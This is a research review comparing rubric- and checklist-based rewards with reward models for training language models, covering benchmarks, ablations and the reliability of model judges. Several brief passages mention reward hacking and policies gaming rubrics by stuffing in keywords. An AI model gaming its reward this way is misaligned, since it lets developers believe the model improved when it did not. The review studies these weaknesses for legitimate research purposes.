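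The researchers suggest two reasons why candidate-based checklists might train better. One is that RLCF needs high-quality, detailed and objective checklists. The ratings support this only partly, because candidate-based checklists were only slightly more objective (by 3.4 points when rated by hand and 0.8 when rated by GPT-4o). Atomicity is therefore the more likely explanation. If so, graded scoring may have reduced the effect, because this judge can give 50 to an email that meets half of a compound item, while a yes/no judge would have to give it full credit or none.

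Their other explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions in post-training, so a checklist that mostly restates the instruction would add little new, while one written after looking at failed answers would add more. The InFoBench result is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because training on direct checklists improved the policy a good deal on that benchmark. A better test would be to repeat the comparison on a policy without post-training, where the advantage of candidate-based checklists should shrink if the explanation is right. The researchers applied RLCF to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't report a run with direct checklists on that model.

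Two other differences could have contributed to the gain. Importance weights appear only in the paper's description of the candidate-based method, so part of the gain may come from weighting the items. The sample answers also came from models in the policy's own family, including one of the same size, so the generator may have been listing mistakes this policy tends to make. If so, samples from an unrelated model might help less.

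On InFoBench and FollowBench, training with the same judge produced a better policy with a direct checklist than with no checklist, so these results don't show that a checklist needs sample answers to be useful for training. The added programs may account for some of the improvement, because removing them from the candidate-based version reduced its FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8.

### Where reward models still win

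The paper's title claims that checklists are better than reward models. The researchers tested two prominent reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, by using them to choose the preferred response in each pair and training the same policy on those choices with DPO. They also trained a policy on UltraFeedback, in which a judge rates every response for the same four qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty.

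Candidate-based RLCF did best on the constraint benchmarks, improving the policy's scores on InFoBench, IFEval and FollowBench. Both reward models raised InFoBench (to 82.0 with Skywork and 83.5 with ArmoRM) but lowered IFEval to about 76 and FollowBench to about 70. UltraFeedback raised InFoBench to only 80.0 and lowered IFEval to 74.6.

The results were different on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general requests that measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's responses to GPT-4's.

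| Training signal | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RLCF | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Skywork was better than RLCF on all four measures, most clearly on AlpacaEval, where it raised the win rate by 11.3 points and RLCF raised it by 2.7. Correcting for response length reduces Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval to 4.4 points. ArmoRM also did better than RLCF on AlpacaEval. When a request contains few explicit constraints, much of the difference between two responses is in qualities such as clarity and judgement. A checklist may not mention these qualities, which a reward model learns from many human comparisons.

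Reward models were also better at predicting human preferences on RewardBench. Checklist scores favored the preferred response in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs, 80.7% of difficult chat pairs, 88.5% of reasoning pairs and 71.4% of safety pairs. The reward model ArmoRM reached 96.9%, 76.8%, 97.3% and 90.5%, trailing only on difficult chat. The generator wrote the checklists for this test without sample answers from other models.

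Criteria drawn from the prompt are naturally weak on safety. If a prompt asks for harmful instructions, a generator that breaks down the request will list what fulfilling it would involve, and a refusal will fail most of the items. Viswanathan and colleagues say they didn't design RLCF to replace safety training.

On constraint following, ArmoRM and Skywork trained worse policies than checklists did, even though the checklists predicted preferences less accurately. Earlier studies also found that a reward model's accuracy on existing pairs is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. One reason may be that reward models are sensitive to irrelevant differences between responses. When prompted for a sentence with the word "dense", a model wrote two good sentences about forests. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Under DPO, a large gap like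 Skywork's would put the pair into the training set and teach the policy to prefer one sentence for no clear reason.

RLCF's gains depended on the starting model. When the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with RLCF, its Arena-Hard win rate stayed at about 19%, and its FollowBench score reached 51.7, compared with 55.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations. RLCF without the verification programs did better on both benchmarks, at 23.1% and 55.3. The programs helped the instruction-tuned model but seem to have hurt the base model, another sign that differences of a few points in these tables may not be stable.

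### Prompt-only rubrics in reinforcement learning

Viswanathan and colleagues left reinforcement learning on newly written responses for future work. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, with rubrics written from the prompt alone. A small model first gives the prompt one of six task labels, such as creative writing or decision support. GPT-5 then writes the rubric from the prompt and instructions that depend on the label, so this is direct generation with some added guidance about the type of task. It is given no responses, reference answers or preferences. Some of the source datasets include reference responses, but the researchers used only the prompts.

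The instructions for GPT-5 are meant to make up for the missing sample answers. They explain that the rubric will serve as a training reward and warn against criteria that nearly every response will meet or that a policy could satisfy by stuffing in keywords. They ask for criteria that catch violations of explicit constraints, criteria that check whether a response does the main task, and, with the most emphasis, criteria that separate responses that are all broadly acceptable. Checking whether the email to the landlord mentions the heating would do little to separate such responses. It would be more useful to check whether the landlord could arrange the repair without writing back, which would also cover access times.

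The judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, so these rubrics aren't strictly binary either. GPT-5 gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3, and the rubric score is the usual weighted average. The complete reward has up to two more components, each scaled from 0 to 1: an overall mark from the judge, given without the rubric, and the share of explicit constraints that generated programs find satisfied. With rubric score s_r, program score s_c and overall mark s_g, the reward is

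R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

or (s_r + αs_g) / (1 + α) if the prompt has no constraint that a program can check. During training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. The overall mark helps early on, when responses differ a lot in quality, and then gives way to the more specific components.

Weng and colleagues also changed how rewards become advantages. They trained with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, on 12,972 prompts with 16 responses to each. As in GRPO, they subtracted the group's average reward, but they then multiplied by 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. If one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, even though the differences in the second are a tenth the size. With the fixed multiplier, the best response has an advantage of 3 in the first group and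 0.3 in the second. In a trial run, the version with the fixed multiplier improved faster and reached a higher peak.

To see what each component contributed, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times with the same prompts and settings, changing only the reward. They measured instruction following with IFEval and writing with WritingBench, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
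|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model (newer version) | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge's overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

A rubric written from the prompt was enough to improve the policy by 7.6 points on IFEval and 7.5 on WritingBench. It also raised the policy's score on IFBench, another test of verifiable constraints, from 13.4 to 18.9. Scripts score both IFEval and IFBench, so the gains on those two tests can't come only from learning what a model judge scores highly.

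The rubric did no better than the judge's overall mark on IFEval, but it scored 4.7 points higher on WritingBench. The reward model scored slightly higher than the rubric on writing but showed no improvement on IFEval. This resembles the RLCF results, where reward models did well on general requests and badly on explicit constraints.

Programs raised IFEval scores more than combining the rubric with the overall mark did. They are most useful for constraints where a model judge would miscount or overlook a required phrase. The researchers rescored fixed groups of responses to 100 prompts with such constraints. The top-ranked response met every constraint 48.0% of the time without programs and 69.5% of the time with them.

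As with RLCF, the results for ranking existing responses differed from the training results. On RewardBench 2, the same judge scored 77.0 with the rubric and 80.0 with its overall mark. The rubric was 7.4 points worse on precise instruction following, yet the two rewards led to nearly the same IFEval score after training. On safety, the rubric scored 84.1 and the overall mark 90.5, even though GPT-5 was instructed to add safety criteria for risky prompts. Combining the rubric with the overall mark raised the full benchmark score to 84.7.

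The rubric helped a weaker judge more. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the score was 72.2 using the rubric and 66.3 using the overall mark. The quality of the rubric generator also mattered. When the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-5, the score with the stronger judge fell from 77.0 to 75.0.

The ablation used one fairly weak policy. Weng and colleagues trained three others, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, only with the complete reward, which raised their averages over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. In a small blind test, three non-expert annotators compared 150 pairs of responses from the 7B policy before and after training with the complete reward. A majority preferred the trained policy's response in 76 pairs and the untrained policy's in 13, and neither response had a majority in the other 61. These results support the complete reward, but don't show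 how much of the improvement a rubric alone would bring to a stronger model. The researchers also didn't train on rubrics written with sample answers, so RLCF remains the closer comparison of rubrics written with and without them.

### A run with strictly binary criteria

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a software framework for grading with rubrics and includes a small training run in which every criterion is either met or unmet. The run used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, the benchmark by He and colleagues, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt. Experts wrote the criteria, so the run tests binary rewards but provides no evidence about direct generation.

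Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Responses also became 33% shorter on average, so the higher scores didn't come from writing more. But the 0.795 comes from the best of ten checkpoints, which the researchers selected using the same 81 prompts, and this tends to exaggerate the improvement.

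When GPT-5.4 mini judged new responses from both models, the gain fell to 0.023, with the original model scoring 0.772 and the selected model 0.795. Scores improved on 25 prompts, fell on 18 and stayed the same on 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The selected model also did slightly better on most types of IFEval instruction, but that improvement wasn't statistically significant either.

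Training past the selected checkpoint, at step 25, made the policy worse. By step 45, the score on the 81 prompts had fallen to 0.629, well below its starting point. The average score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. This differs from the usual pattern of reward hacking, in which the training reward keeps rising.

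## Rubrics as Rewards: what is lost without a reference answer

Viswanathan and colleagues varied whether the generator saw sample answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues varied whether the generator saw a reference answer, and trained a policy on each kind of rubric. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and released the paper in July 2025. A later version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

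### From an ideal answer to a list of criteria

Besides the medical training set, the paper has a science set of 20,625 prompts. Every prompt in both sets came with a reference answer, and OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote each rubric from the prompt and that answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, near the bottom of the 7 to 20 allowed by the instructions.

Each criterion has one of four labels. An Essential criterion covers a fact or safety check that a valid response must include. An Important one covers key reasoning or completeness, and an Optional one covers style or extra depth. A Pitfall describes a common mistake. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls.

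The instructions also require every criterion to be self-contained, so that someone without medical training could apply it without looking anything up. The rubric therefore has to include the medical facts. The instructions illustrate this with four criteria about finding ureteric stones, which are kidney stones that have moved into the tube leading to the bladder.

| Criterion | Label | Could someone write it from the question alone? |
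|---|---|---|
| Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | Essential | Only if they know the answer |
| Explains that this scan detects stones of varying size and composition | Important | Only if they know the answer |
| States that the final answer is (B) | Optional | They could require a final answer, but not the letter |
| Fails to identify (B) as correct | Pitfall | They could require a choice, but not the letter |

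The paper's example rubric for a question about bicarbonate has the same division. One criterion requires a dose of about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit doctors use for dissolved salts), a figure that comes from the reference answer. Someone who had read only the question could still require the response to state a dose, give its units and explain the reasoning.

Without a reference, the generator can work out the dose itself and put it in the rubric, as GPT-4o did with the derivative in Furuhashi and colleagues' Specify method. Or it can write a vaguer criterion, such as "gives the correct dose", which leaves the judge to work out the dose. A reference helps the judge as well as the generator, because a weak judge can check for "150 mEq" even if it couldn't have calculated it.

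### One overall mark beat the weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested explicit aggregation, which is the weighted sum, and implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives the response a single mark based on the whole rubric. The weights in the sum were 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall.

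Rubrics as Rewards compared these with a mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric, and with a mark the judge gave after comparing the response with the reference answer. Another control used the same four general criteria for every prompt, such as being factually correct and concise. The table gives the results from the paper's first version. HealthBench-1k is a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions.

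| Reward used in training | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Plain mark | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Mark against the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| General criteria, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

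On HealthBench, a single mark beat the weighted sum by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by about 2 with GPT-4o's. The science results, which average four evaluations of each policy, are less certain because the standard deviations for the policies trained on rubrics range from 1.9 to 5.0 points, as large as many of the differences. In the first version of the paper, the best rubric method had a relative gain over the plain mark of 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In the version Gunjal and colleagues published at ICLR, the gains are up to 31% and 7%.

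Gunjal and colleagues think the single mark works better because the judge can decide how much each criterion matters for a given prompt, while the formula's weights are fixed. The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. The instructions tell the generator to begin a pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", followed by the fault, and to give it a negative weight. The formula gives pitfalls a positive weight, so any pitfall the researchers didn't rephrase as good behaviour would reward the fault.

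If the four criteria about ureteric stones made up a whole rubric, their weights would sum to 2.8. A response that recommends and explains the right scan but never gives the letter should earn 1.7 points, for a reward of 0.61. A judge that reads the pitfall literally would award another 0.8 points because the response does not mention (B), raising the reward to 0.89. The same judge would give a perfect response only 0.71, because it mentions (B) and so fails the pitfall. A judge that gives one overall mark can tell from the label that the pitfall describes a fault.

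Weights and pitfalls made little difference under implicit aggregation. In a separate experiment with o3-mini rubrics written from references, the full rubric scored 37.2 on HealthBench. Removing the weights gave 37.6, removing the pitfalls gave 38.4, and keeping only the Essential criteria gave 35.6. Replacing the rubric with general criteria lowered the score to 29.0. The researchers suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate because writing them requires anticipating the policy's mistakes.

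A judge that gives a single mark instead of summing yes/no verdicts can reward qualities the rubric doesn't mention, which can partly make up for an incomplete rubric. The reference ablation uses this kind of mark, so it may underestimate how much harm the omissions would do under a strict sum.

### The reference ablation

For the ablation, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench examples and tested them on 1,000 others. HealthBench provides physicians' criteria as well as expert answers, which served as references.

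| Training method | Score | Change from plain mark |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Mark against the reference answer | 31.7 | +7.8 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0 | +8.1 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 | +10.9 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9 | +12.0 |

The rubric written without a reference gained 8.1 points over the plain mark, about two-thirds of the 12.0 points gained by the reference-guided rubric. It did about as well as giving the judge the expert answer with no rubric. Training the policy to imitate the expert answers gave the worst result, so these answers were far more useful for grading than for imitation.

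The researchers then compared generators, none of which saw a reference.

| Generator | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7 |
| o3-mini | 32.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1 |

When only the reference changes, o3-mini's rubrics score 32.4 here without one and 35.9 with one, a gap of 3.5 points. The 32.0 in the ablation also appears to be for o3-mini without a reference, which would make the gap 3.9. Using GPT-4o instead of o3-mini closes about half of the gap, and GPT-4o's rubrics come within 0.6 points of the human-written ones.

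Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference answer, but the difference in the ablation is only 0.3 points (32.0 versus 31.7). The policy trained on Qwen 32B's rubrics did slightly worse than the one trained on reference-based marks.

Neither table includes uncertainty estimates, but scores can differ by about a point between apparently identical experiments. With a reference, o3-mini's rubrics score 35.9 in the ablation and 37.2 in the experiment on parts of the rubric. Without a reference, they score 32.0 in one table and 32.4 in the other.

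The size of the test gives a similar estimate. If we assume that scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of almost 1 point. The error on a difference between two policies would be roughly 1 to 1.3 points, depending on how correlated their scores are, and randomness in training would add to this. The 3.5-point gain from the reference is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The test can't show whether physicians write better rubrics than GPT-4o working from the prompt, or whether Qwen 7B really beats Qwen 32B.

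### Is an expert's answer crucial?

The reference answer helped o3-mini generate rubrics, and none of the six generators matched o3-mini's reference-guided score without one. But the reference supplied about a third of the total gain, and a better generator could partly replace it. Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that expert guidance is "crucial" for generating rubrics is therefore too strong.

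GPT-4o's result doesn't show that strong generators can do without references either, because GPT-4o never received one on these prompts. In the larger medical experiment, where both generators had references, policies trained with GPT-4o's rubrics scored higher than those trained with o3-mini's, by 0.9 points with a single mark and 4.2 points with the weighted sum. A reference might therefore raise GPT-4o's score as well.

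It is also unclear what the references supplied. Policies trained on rubrics from o3-mini and from Qwen 7B, a much smaller model, differed by only half a point. This suggests that missing medical facts were not o3-mini's main problem, since the gap should then have been larger. The references may instead have shown the generator what HealthBench's physicians value, such as when a response should ask a follow-up question. The references and the test criteria come from the same project, so learning its preferences could raise the score without improving the policy's medical advice in general.

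The result for human-written rubrics counts somewhat against this explanation. Physicians wrote those rubrics for the same project as the test criteria, so the rubrics should reflect the project's preferences most directly. But policies trained on them scored 1.1 points lower than policies trained on the model's reference-guided rubrics. Testing the trained policies on an unrelated set of medical conversations would help separate medical knowledge from familiarity with HealthBench.

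Rubrics as Rewards also tests how well judges recognise the better of two responses. OpenAI's o3 produced a worse version of each expert answer, for example by removing a safety warning or making specific advice vague, and people checked that it was worse. The revised paper has 3,027 of these pairs. Judges ranging from a model with 3 billion parameters to o3-mini scored both responses. They preferred the expert answer most often with reference-guided rubrics, less often with rubrics written without a reference, and least often with no rubric. The gains from rubrics were largest for small judges.

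This test strongly favours reference-guided rubrics, because the preferred response in each pair is an expert answer from HealthBench. If the generator used that answer as its reference, it wrote criteria about the details that o3 later removed or blurred. In training, the judge compares responses that all come from the policy and may be good or bad in ways the reference doesn't cover. The comparison between rubrics without references and plain scores doesn't have this problem, and it shows that criteria written from the prompt help a judge notice that a medical answer has become worse.

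Rubrics also helped when judges of different sizes supplied the training reward. With Qwen 7B as judge, the policy scored 26.7 with rubrics and 22.0 with plain marks. The scores were 25.0 and 24.9 with Qwen 14B, and 27.9 and 25.3 with GPT-4o-mini, so the advantage didn't shrink steadily as the judge grew.

### A wrong reference, or one of several good answers

A reference makes a rubric more specific, which can do harm if the specific requirement is wrong or too narrow. For example, doctors don't all calculate the bicarbonate dose in the same way. A common formula multiplies the patient's weight by the shortfall in bicarbonate per litre and by a factor, commonly between about 0.3 and 0.5, for how widely bicarbonate spreads through the body. For a 50 kg patient who is short by 10 mEq per litre, a factor of 0.3 gives 150 mEq and 0.5 gives 250 mEq.

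Suppose the reference answer uses 0.3, and the generator writes three criteria from it: an Essential one for reaching about 150 mEq, an Important one for showing the calculation, and an Optional one for advising a repeat blood test after treatment. With the paper's weights, a response that says only "150 mEq" earns 1.0 of 2.0 points. A response that calculates 250 mEq with the other factor, shows its work and advises a repeat test also earns 1.0. The judge has applied the criteria correctly, but the bare number and the careful answer get the same reward.

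A better criterion would require the response to state its factor and calculate the dose consistently. A generator could write this criterion without a reference if it had information that more than one factor is in use. The same problem can arise with the email to the landlord. If the reference offers Thursday morning for the repair, a criterion that requires Thursday would penalize an equally useful email that offers Friday. The criterion should instead require a time when the tenant is at home.

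If the reference is wrong, GRPO will reinforce the error. Only responses that repeat the reference's incorrect dose earn the Essential points, so the reward rises as the model learns the mistake, which looks like progress. A rubric written from the prompt alone can contain the same kind of error if the generator miscalculates. A reference therefore improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the generator would be without it.

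Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness and clarity of the references limit the quality of their rubrics. Their warning to the generator that the reference isn't exhaustive may stop it from treating everything the reference omits as irrelevant. The warning doesn't help if the reference contains a false statement, because the generator has been instructed to treat the reference as correct.

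*ARES* (Li, Bao et al., 2026) bases reference answers on documents to prevent such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads a document from a pretraining collection and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric in a single call. Another model checks whether the answer is faithful to the document and whether the rubric covers the question's main requirements. Filtering left 101,847 examples with an average of about 11 criteria each. The faithfulness check protects against invented facts, but a document can itself be wrong or out of date.

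*ARES* also supports the finding that references are better for grading than for imitation. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.5 on HealthBench and 54.9 on IFEval after reinforcement learning with the rubrics, compared with 35.8 and 46.4 after fine-tuning on the reference answers from the same data. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, scoring 50.6 to the other's 49.4.

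### Later tests of references and generators

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Gunjal and colleagues' ablation with newer, stronger generators. The 3.5-point gap was measured with a model from early 2025, and a current model might gain more or less from a reference. Several later experiments test related questions.

*PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, may come closest to measuring what is lost without a reference answer. Its full method combines two sets of criteria, labelled R_Q and R_A, which probably stand for question and answer. If so, using only the question-based criteria lowered performance by 0.97 and 0.21 points on two measures, and using only the answer-based ones lowered it by 1.87 and 1.11. Replacing the rubric generator with a weaker model lowered it by 2.00 and 1.18, slightly more than removing either set of criteria.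 On this reading, the question supplies requirements that the answer doesn't, so a reference works better as an addition to the prompt than as a replacement for it. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation instead of using the rubric score as a GRPO reward.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests giving the judge a reference solution along with the rubric, which also improved the trained models' research plans. This is consistent with the idea that a reference is useful partly because it gives the judge information it lacks, which a developer could provide without changing the rubric.

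The results on generator strength are mixed. In *Writer-R1* (2026), Qwen3-32B writes a rubric from a creative prompt in a single call. Fine-tuning with these rubrics scored 0.006 lower than fine-tuning without rubrics, which is effectively no difference. Fine-tuning with rubrics from a method that first discovered criteria and then consolidated them scored 0.091 higher than that baseline. Reinforcement learning improved the policies trained with either kind of rubric. The procedure for writing the rubric mattered even though the same model supplied the example responses for both methods.

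In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an AI agent divides crafting tasks into subtasks and writes a rubric for each. The agent succeeded in 72.3% of tasks when the policy both wrote and applied the rubrics, and in 71.4% when Kimi, a frontier model, wrote them and the policy applied them. Using one rubric for every subtask lowered success to 67.8%. As in the HealthBench experiments, general criteria did clearly worse than specific ones. But here a stronger generator gave no benefit, perhaps because a crafting subtask requires less specialist knowledge than a medical question.

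*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reference answers to train a rubric generator. A student model writes a rubric from the question alone, while a teacher version of the same model is also given the reference answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's at each word of the student's rubric. The student can then write rubrics for questions that have no reference, although any mistakes in the original references may carry over.

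They then give the learned rubrics to a teacher that guides a reasoning model word by word, so the rubrics shape training but aren't used as rewards. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9 across six benchmarks before training, 69.6 after GRPO with rubric rewards, and 70.6 after training with this method. These results combine the effects of the learned rubrics and the new training method, so they don't show how well the rubrics would work as rewards.

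### Specific criteria still need a careful judge

*MetaRubric*, a recent method, uses references in several parts of training. To write an initial rubric, its generator receives the prompt, a reference answer and any expert annotations, and is instructed to treat these as the authority on the facts. It is also instructed not to use candidate responses to decide what the rubric should require. For HealthBench, the method starts with the physicians' criteria instead.

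Fan and Yoon found that a judge can award credit for a specific requirement even when the response doesn't meet it. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

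To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response to remove all the content needed to meet one criterion but keep the general statements. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and kept the required content, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0%.

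Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiments. Their prompt was different and they used a single mark, so the 82.0% figure doesn't apply directly. But if their judge made similar mistakes, those mistakes would have reduced the benefit of specific criteria, and the difference between rubrics with and without a reference answer might have been larger with a stricter judge.

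*MetaRubric* has the judge score each criterion on whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores determines the credit. A small model also reads the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts from the reference, which adds to the reward. During training, another model revises unclear criteria, and the weights increase for the types of criteria the policy fails most often.

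On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with *MetaRubric*. Removing the evidence checks lowered the final score by 1.2 points. The method revised 45% of HealthBench's physician-written criteria at least once, which suggests that even expert criteria need clearer wording before a model judge can apply them. But a new policy trained on the finished rubric, with no further revisions, scored only 9.0, so better wording alone doesn't explain the improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

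## RubricBench: model-written criteria against human-written ones

Training one policy on model-written rubrics and another on human-written ones shows which rubrics work better, but not what the worse ones got wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds directly, using 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a yes/no rubric for each prompt. A judge then chose between the responses using the experts' rubric, a rubric it had written from the prompt, or no rubric.

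### Choosing the pairs and writing the rubrics

The pairs come from three preference datasets (HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2) and cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues considered most pairs in these datasets too easy, so they kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The prompt sets several requirements, some of which the reader has to infer. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the prompt doesn't say so.
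- The worse response looks better. It is at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one, has superior formatting, or sounds more confident.
- The final answer doesn't settle which response is better, because the reasoning contains at least two distinct errors, such as invented steps or a forgotten constraint.

A judge biased toward long, well-formatted responses will often choose wrongly on such pairs, and can score below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on RubricBench than on ordinary pairs, such as those in Zhou and Tan's test.

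The experts wrote their rubrics without seeing the responses, so they had the same information as a model doing direct generation. Two annotators each wrote a rubric for the prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only criteria on which they agreed. Most finished rubrics have four to six criteria. Some cover requirements the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The researchers also tested some of the human rubrics on other responses to check that they could separate good from bad, an advantage the models' rubrics did not have.

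### A gap of 26 points

The table gives each judge's pairwise accuracy in percent. The gap is the difference between the two rubric columns. For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper prints a gap of 27.3, but the two accuracies differ by 28.3.

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
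| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| Average | 82.6 | 56.2 | 26.4 | 50.4 |

The judges' own rubrics raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, but much of that comes from DeepSeek-v3.2. The other six judges gained an average of 3.5 points. Human rubrics added another 26.4 points, and this further gain is about as large for most of the newer models as for GPT-4o-mini.

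Extra computation didn't close the accuracy gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and repeatedly refining a rubric lowered it from 46.7% to 45.7%. Gemini 3 Flash changed by less than a point in both tests. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, 17 points higher than with its own complete rubric.

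The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred response in 25% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and in 91% with human-written ones. RLCF's checklists had a milder form of the same weakness, because a refusal fails criteria drawn from the details of the request.

The results without human rubrics depend heavily on the setup. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with its own rubric (51.8%) than without one (56.1%). Across five judges, average accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, scored 61.1% and 60.3%. GPT-OSS-120B still did much better with human rubrics, scoring 83.1% against 59.0% with its own. There is therefore strong evidence that human rubrics are much better on these pairs, but only weak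 evidence that self-written rubrics help at all.

### Coverage, precision and accuracy

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a judge chooses between two responses when using a rubric, while coverage and precision describe the rubric's contents. Coverage is H/M, where M is the number of criteria in the human rubric and H is the number of those that also appear in the generated rubric. Precision is the share of generated criteria that people also consider relevant. Zhang and colleagues estimate it as 1 − U/K, where K is the number of generated criteria and U is the number that match no human criterion.

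Suppose experts write five criteria for the email to the landlord: the repair, Monday, the word limit, politeness and times for access. Two emails differ only on the last criterion, which the better email meets and the other doesn't. The table shows how three generated rubrics would score them.

| Generated rubric | Coverage | Precision | Better email | Other email | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
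| Every human criterion except access | 80% | 100% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Tie |
| Access and four invented criteria | 20% | 20% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Right |
| Every human criterion and five invented ones | 100% | 50% | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Wrong |

In the middle row, each email happens to meet two of the invented criteria, so those criteria cancel out. In the last row, the worse email meets three invented criteria and the better one meets only one. If every pair were like this one, the rubric with the lowest coverage and precision would have perfect pairwise accuracy. Coverage and precision count all criteria equally, while accuracy depends on the ones that separate the two responses.

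The researchers measured the rubrics of TICK, CheckEval and three other methods that prompt a model for criteria: RocketEval, Auto-Rubric and OpenRubric.

| Method | Criteria per prompt | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 23.8% |
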